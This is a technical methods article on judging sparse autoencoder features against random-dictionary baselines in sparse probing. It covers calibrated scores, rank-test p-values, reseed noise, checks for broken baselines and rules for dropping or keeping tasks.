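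A random SAE can match a trained SAE's average L0 even if its individual latents fire at different rates. Chanin used a single threshold in his random SAE, although the trained SAE's thresholds ranged from 2.59 to 16.76, because random directions have no learned structure that separate thresholds could be fitted to. But with a single threshold, a random direction that lies along the average activation may fire on most tokens, and others may never fire. A stricter match would pair each random latent with a trained one and set its threshold so that both fire equally often. This would also match the number of latents that never fire, which make up about half of the example SAE.

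Regularisation is easy to get wrong because random projections may be on a different scale from SAE latents. A feature with small values needs a large weight, so a penalty on weights affects it more. Delisle and Tan avoid this by standardising the features, which gives each one a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They repeat the standardisation and feature selection within each training fold, and choose the penalty from six values by cross-validation. A researcher should run these steps separately for every random dictionary.

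Karvonen and colleagues leave out the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text, because some SAEs were not trained on them. The random dictionaries should exclude them too, since including them can weaken the baseline.

### Why one random dictionary is not enough

Some random dictionaries contain better directions for a task than others by chance. Chanin's random score of 0.744 has a standard deviation of 0.008, but this seems to come from evaluating one random dictionary three times, which would leave out the variation between dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues trained each frozen encoder from three seeds, and their one-latent scores for uniform directions had standard deviations between 0.010 and 0.026, depending on the model, layer and SAE design.

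Fully random dictionaries need no training beyond setting the thresholds. Chanin reports that SAEBench's sparse probing test takes 20 to 40 minutes per SAE on one H100 GPU, and sae-probes takes 5 to 15 minutes once the activations are stored. Testing 19 random dictionaries would therefore take about 6 to 13 hours on sparse probing, or 2 to 5 hours on sae-probes. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on an A100 GPU to train each of their SAEs. At that rate, training 19 SAEs with frozen encoders would take more than nine days. It makes sense to measure the spread with many fully random dictionaries and to train only a few frozen SAEs.

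Each task needs its own row in the results because both the baseline and the noise vary between tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues had 1,945 test examples per task on average, but only about 100 for the smallest. An accuracy of 0.86 has a standard error of 0.008 with 1,945 examples and 0.035 with 100. A gap of 0.05 between an SAE and the random mean could easily be due to chance on the tasks with the smallest test sets.

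### Uniform or covariance-matched directions

If the researcher draws directions uniformly, the baseline measures how well arbitrary directions perform. An SAE might beat this baseline just because training has turned its latents towards the directions where the activations vary most. If the researcher instead draws directions from the activations' covariance, the baseline measures how well directions perform with only that advantage.

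The choice of random baseline can also matter a lot outside probing. Earlier work had found that replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction changed a language model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a uniformly random direction, which researchers took as a sign that SAE errors were pathological. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with random directions that matched the activations' covariance. These directions generally had effects much closer to those of the SAE errors, though this varied between layers, so most of the apparent pathology had come from a baseline that ignored the covariance.

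Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in an earlier covariance-matched baseline, which drew an artificial activation and moved the real activation towards it. That direction contains the negative of the real activation, so the baseline partly measured the effect of removing it. They instead drew two artificial activations and used the difference between them as the direction.

The results for individual SAE latents also became less clear with this baseline. For every SAE tested, moving an activation along a latent's decoder direction affected the predictions more than moving it in a uniformly random direction. Decoder directions had larger effects than the covariance-matched directions in some SAEs and smaller effects in others, depending on the SAE's design and L0.

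In Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoders, covariance-matched directions usually scored lower on probing than uniform ones, so they are not always the harder baseline to beat. Uniform directions are therefore the sensible main baseline for a sparse probe, with covariance-matched results reported alongside. Taking the better of the two on each task would make the baseline slightly too strong, because some of the higher scores would be due to chance.

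The researcher should estimate the covariance from general text. Korznikov and colleagues used 100,000 tokens of web text, drew vectors from a normal distribution with that covariance and scaled them to length 1. The researcher could also use differences between real activations, which behaved much like the artificial vectors in Lee and Heimersheim's experiments. But if these differences came from the benchmark's own texts, they would contain information about the classes, because the difference between the activations for a nurse's biography and a lawyer's points partly along the class difference.

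### Korznikov and colleagues' checklist

Korznikov and colleagues recommend four steps for anyone who uses standard scores to claim that a new SAE design learns meaningful features:

1. Train the three frozen baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE. Draw the directions from the covariance for the frozen decoder, and uniformly for the frozen encoder and the soft-frozen decoder.
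2. Evaluate the new SAE and all three baselines on every metric that supports the claim.
3. Use several seeds where feasible, to confirm that the gaps are stable.
4. Read the gap on each metric separately instead of giving one verdict of pass or fail.

This is a good minimum for a claim about SAEs in general. For a sparse probe, the frozen encoder is the most relevant of the three, because the probe never uses the decoder. The checklist doesn't include a fully random dictionary, which takes less compute and leaves less for training to adjust. It also has no requirement for results on individual tasks or for the size of the gap. Korznikov and colleagues write only that a design that "substantially outperforms" the baselines has stronger evidence of real feature learning.

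### The calibrated score

A gap of 0.11 means different things depending on how much room there was above the random features. The calibrated score takes this into account:

$$\text{calibrated score} = \frac{s - r}{c - r}$$

Here $s$ is the score of the tested features, $r$ is the mean score of the random dictionaries, and $c$ is a ceiling, such as the score of a dense probe on the same activations. The result is 0 if the tested features do no better than random ones, 1 if they reach the ceiling, and negative if they do worse than random ones.

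Chanin's trained SAE had $s = 0.858$ with five latents, and his random SAE had $r = 0.744$. If we assume that a dense probe would reach $c = 0.95$ on these tasks, then

$$\frac{0.858 - 0.744}{0.95 - 0.744} = \frac{0.114}{0.206} \approx 0.55$$

The SAE closes about 55 percent of the gap between random features and the ceiling. The same score looks better when measured from chance, where $(0.858 - 0.5)/(0.95 - 0.5)$ is about 0.80, but random features alone would score 0.54 on that scale.

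Some papers measure accuracy from chance, which can make a dictionary look closer to a trained SAE than it would if measured from a random-feature baseline. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a dictionary that needs no training because it comes directly from the matrix a language model uses to turn its final activation into predictions. On four sparse probing datasets with Gemma 3-4B, this dictionary kept 92 to 100 percent of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy. By the same measure, Chanin's random SAE kept 68 percent. If random features did equally well on Gemma 3-4B, a dictionary that kept 92 percent would have kept only about three quarters of the trained SAE's gain over random features, which is still impressive for a dictionary without training.

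### Choosing the ceiling

The calibrated score depends on $c$, so researchers should measure $c$ rather than assume a value. The score for Chanin's SAE would be 73 percent with $c = 0.90$ and 45 percent with $c = 1$.

The dense probe should read the same tokens as the sparse one, with the same pooling. Its penalty should be chosen by cross-validation, since overfitting would make the ceiling too low. If researchers try several kinds of dense probe, they should choose between them on validation data, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with their five baseline methods. The dense probe's score is only an estimate of the best possible score, and a sparse probe may beat it when the labels are noisy or the data scarce, which gives a calibrated score above 1.

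In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured a performance ceiling by training dense logistic regression probes on two million artificial activations to detect each of the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes had a mean F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. They conclude that the gap is a real limitation of current SAE designs. But without a random baseline, we can't tell how much of the possible improvement over random features the SAE achieved. It would be 75 percent if random features had an F1 of 0.60, but only 46 percent if they had 0.80.

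The dense probes also had a mean AUC of 0.9999, so there was almost no room for a higher AUC. A researcher should compute $s$, $r$ and $c$ with the same score, since one can infer little about accuracy or F1 from a ceiling measured in AUC.

### When the ceiling is close to the baseline

The calibrated score becomes unstable when $c$ is close to $r$. If $C$ is the calibrated score, small errors in the three inputs change it by approximately

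$$\Delta C \approx \frac{\Delta s - (1 - C)\,\Delta r - C\,\Delta c}{c - r}$$

All three errors are divided by $c - r$. With 1,000 test texts, an accuracy of 0.858 has a standard error of about 0.011. In Chanin's example, where $c - r$ is 0.206, an error of that size in $s$ changes the calibrated score by about 0.05. If random features instead scored 0.95, the SAE 0.96 and the dense probe 0.97, the calibrated score would be 0.5, but an error in $s$ of one standard error, about 0.006, would change it by 0.3. If the SAE made two more mistakes per hundred texts, the calibrated score would fall to −0.5.

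Averaging the calibrated scores of several tasks makes this worse, because one bad ratio can outweigh all the others. Suppose that on one task $s - r$ is 0.10 and $c - r$ is 0.20, so the calibrated score is 0.5. On another, $s - r$ is −0.02 and $c - r$ is 0.004, which gives −5. The average is −2.25, although the SAE was only slightly worse than random features on one task and clearly better on the other. It is better to add up the gaps first:

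$$\frac{\sum (s - r)}{\sum (c - r)} = \frac{0.10 - 0.02}{0.20 + 0.004} \approx 0.39$$

This gives more weight to tasks with more room for improvement over the random features. The researcher should still report the three raw scores for each task, so that readers can see how each ratio was calculated.

### Probe error reduction

A similar ratio already exists for control tasks. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, tested whether language models' vectors for the names of cities and countries could predict where those places are and how many people live there. For a control, they shuffled the target values at random, trained the probe again, and averaged the error over ten shuffles. They then defined probe error reduction as

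$$\text{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

If error is one minus accuracy and random features are the control, PER is $(s - r)/(1 - r)$, which is the calibrated score with a ceiling of 1. For Chanin's SAE, this is 45 percent. Shuffled labels can't replace random features here because they give a score close to guessing. On a balanced yes-or-no task, their error would be about 0.5, which would raise PER to 72 percent.

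PER is convenient for tasks such as predicting a location, where the error is in kilometres and has no natural chance level. But it can be misleading if the control gives unusual results. When Liétard and colleagues predicted countries' populations with a linear probe, GPT-2 had the highest PER of the six models, 0.372, despite having the largest error on the real task. Its error on the shuffled data was also unusually high, which made its PER look good. A bad random dictionary could make an SAE look better than it is in the same way.

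### A rank test

The calibrated score measures how large the gap is. A rank test checks whether the luck of drawing random directions could explain it. The researcher draws $B$ random dictionaries and counts how many, $b$, score at least as well as the tested SAE. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{B + 1}$$

If the SAE were no better than another random dictionary, it would be equally likely to take any of the $B + 1$ places in a ranking with $B$ random dictionaries. The chance that at most $b$ of them would score at least as high as the SAE would then be $(b+1)/(B+1)$. With 19 random dictionaries, an SAE that beats them all ($b = 0$) has $p = 1/20 = 0.05$. With 18, the lowest possible $p$ is 0.053, so reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19 random dictionaries, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99.

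The share of random dictionaries that did at least as well as the SAE, $b/B$, is not a valid p-value. In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain that this share is an unbiased estimate of the tail probability, but using it as a p-value usually produces too many false positives. With 20 random dictionaries, $b/B$ is at most 0.05 when $b$ is 0 or 1. If the SAE is no better than random, this happens with probability 2/21, or 9.5 percent, almost twice the intended 5 percent.

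*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives conditions under which the corrected formula is exact for permutations, including that the random permutations differ from one another and from the original arrangement. Random dictionaries practically never repeat, but their scores can tie because accuracy on 1,000 texts changes in steps of 0.001. The formula counts ties in favour of the random dictionaries, which makes the p-value slightly too high, a safer error than making it too low.

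Testing many tasks separately causes a bigger problem, because an SAE with no advantage over random dictionaries would beat all 19 of them on about 6 of 113 tasks by luck. Phipson and Smyth give a similar example from genetics, where 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes would produce about 30 p-values of exactly zero with the wrong formula, even if no gene had any effect. Correcting for the number of tests afterward cannot remove these zeros. With the right formula and a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, 113 tasks would require at least 2,259 random dictionaries.

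A less demanding solution is to choose one summary in advance, such as the average over all tasks, and compute it for the SAE and each of the 19 dictionaries. This needs only one test, and the results for individual tasks then help explain the average without separate claims of significance.

A low p-value would also show only that the learned directions help, which few people would doubt, but not how much. In Chanin's comparison, the gap was far larger than any plausible spread between random dictionaries, so the SAE would probably have beaten any practical number of them. The test also doesn't account for chance variation from the choice of test texts, since every dictionary is scored on the same ones, or from training the SAE.

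### Reseed noise

Benchmark scores can change even when the SAE stays the same, because the evaluation itself uses random numbers. Chanin measured this by running each SAEBench test five times on the same SAE. With $s_d$ as the standard deviation of these five scores, two SAEs evaluated once each differ reliably, at the 95 percent level, only if the gap exceeds

$$t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s_d\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s_d$$

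The factor $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for noise in both scores. We use $t_{0.025,4} \approx 2.78$, from the t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. For an SAE with about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the thresholds on the original sparse probing test were 0.035 with one latent and 0.012 with five. On sae-probes, they were 0.004 and 0.008.

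For $S$ evaluations of each SAE, Chanin gives the threshold

$$t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \cdot s_d\sqrt{2/S}$$

This is about $2.3\,s_d$ for three evaluations and $1.5\,s_d$ for five. The paper rounds these to $1.6\,s_d$ and $1.0\,s_d$, but those figures do not follow from the formula. The 1.6 would be right for three evaluations if the noise were known exactly, while 1.0 is too low even then. The thresholds for sparse probing are therefore:

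| Latents in the probe | $s_d$ | One evaluation each | Three each | Five each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

Korznikov and colleagues evaluated the BatchTopK SAE on the same layer. With one latent, the trained SAE scored 0.029 higher than the best frozen one, which is below the single-evaluation threshold of 0.035. With five latents, the gap was 0.052, more than four times the threshold of 0.012.

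This comparison is only a rough guide because noise varies between SAEs. Chanin repeated the measurement on three other SAEs, and the standard deviation for one latent ranged from 0.003 to 0.009. The threshold for the Gemma SAE with 16,000 latents would be only about 0.016, so a gap of 0.029 would exceed it. The thresholds for five latents varied less, from 0.012 to 0.016. Random dictionaries may also be noisier than trained ones. In Chanin's comparison with five latents, the random SAE's standard deviation was 0.008, twice that of the trained SAE, so a threshold based only on the trained SAE would be too low.

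Reseed noise also leaves out differences between training runs. Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE had standard deviations of 0.026 and 0.025 over three training seeds, much larger than the noise from repeating an evaluation. With this variation included, the gap of 0.029 is about 1.7 standard errors and the gap of 0.052 is about 3.1. The five-latent result is still fairly convincing, but much less so than a comparison with 0.012 suggests.

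Using more tasks also seems to reduce this variation. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports scores on the 113 tasks for SAEs trained from five seeds on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. In one setting, the standard deviation of the accuracy was 0.004 with one latent and 0.002 with five. That is about a tenth of the spread Korznikov and colleagues found with fewer datasets, though the SAEs are not directly comparable because these were trained on rescaled activations.

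A researcher who wants to claim that a new SAE design beats random features should train it from several seeds. Repeating the evaluation on one trained SAE supports only a claim about that SAE. Chanin trained four similar designs from three seeds each and found that a different design scored best on one-latent sparse probing with each seed.

### Checking that the baseline works

One of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines was a Llama JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder drawn from the covariance. It explained none of the variance, and it scored exactly 0.500 on sparse probing for all three seeds. Perhaps its latents never fired, which would have given the probe the same input for every text.

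A broken baseline makes the tested SAE look better. In this setting, the trained SAE scored 0.798 with one latent, and the working random baseline, a frozen decoder with uniform directions, scored 0.685, a gap of 0.113. Averaging the broken baseline with the working one would lower the random score to about 0.593 and almost double the gap. In a rank test, a broken dictionary can never beat a working SAE, so each one added lowers the p-value without providing evidence.

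Other scores may not reveal the failure. On causal editing, the broken SAE scored 0.485, the same as the frozen decoder with uniform directions. Poor reconstruction also doesn't reliably mean poor probing results. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a JumpReLU SAE with a frozen encoder explained about −2 percent of the variance, slightly worse than always predicting the average activation. It still scored 0.652 on probing with one latent and 0.720 with five, so its latents carried information.

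The most direct check is to count how many latents fire, and how often, on the benchmark's texts. If a dictionary has almost no active latents, or each probe gives the same answer for every text, the researcher should fix the thresholds or draw a new dictionary. They should never exclude a dictionary because of its score alone. They should also run the same check on the tested SAE and report how many dictionaries they replaced.

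### Dropping, repairing or keeping a task

Once the baseline works, its scores can also show which tasks are useful for comparing features. The decision should depend only on the random features, the dense probe and the texts:

| Finding | What to do |
|---|---|
| The dense probe is close to chance | Check the labels and try another layer; drop the task if this doesn't help |
| Random features are close to the dense probe because of a surface cue | Repair the task by removing or balancing the cue |
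| Random features are close to the dense probe and there is no obvious cue | Try fewer latents or a harder contrast; otherwise drop the task from comparisons between dictionaries |
| Random features are clearly below the dense probe | Keep the task, whatever the SAE scores |

Whether $c$ and $r$ count as close depends on the noise in the scores. For the calibrated score to have a standard error of at most about 0.2, $c - r$ should be at least five times the standard error of a single score. At accuracies around 0.86, that is a gap of about 0.055 with 1,000 test texts and 0.17 with 100. Collecting more test texts is sometimes enough to make a task usable.

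A task that has been made harder, for example by comparing nurses only with physicians, needs its own random baseline and dense probe, since the change may lower the scores of both. If a task remains too easy, its results may still be worth reporting separately as evidence that the information is present.

The last row applies even if the SAE does no better than random features. If a dense probe reaches 0.95 and both the SAE and the random dictionaries score 0.70, the activation contains the information but the SAE has failed to isolate it in a few latents. Dropping the task would hide this weakness.

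Choosing tasks by how well the SAE does can make it appear to have an advantage when it has none. Suppose that an SAE is no better than random features on any of 113 tasks, and that chance makes the measured gaps between the two vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the researcher keeps the half of the tasks with the largest gaps, the average gap will be about 0.016, which is above the threshold of 0.012 for five latents.

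A subtler version of this error can occur when the researcher looks only at the random scores. Some tasks will have a low random score by luck, and keeping those makes the gap too large. To avoid this, the researcher can choose tasks using one set of random dictionaries and part of the texts, then measure the gap with new random dictionaries on the remaining texts. Removing tasks on which random features do well also tends to widen the average gap for any good SAE, so the researcher should also publish the results for all the original tasks and give the reason for dropping each task that was removed.
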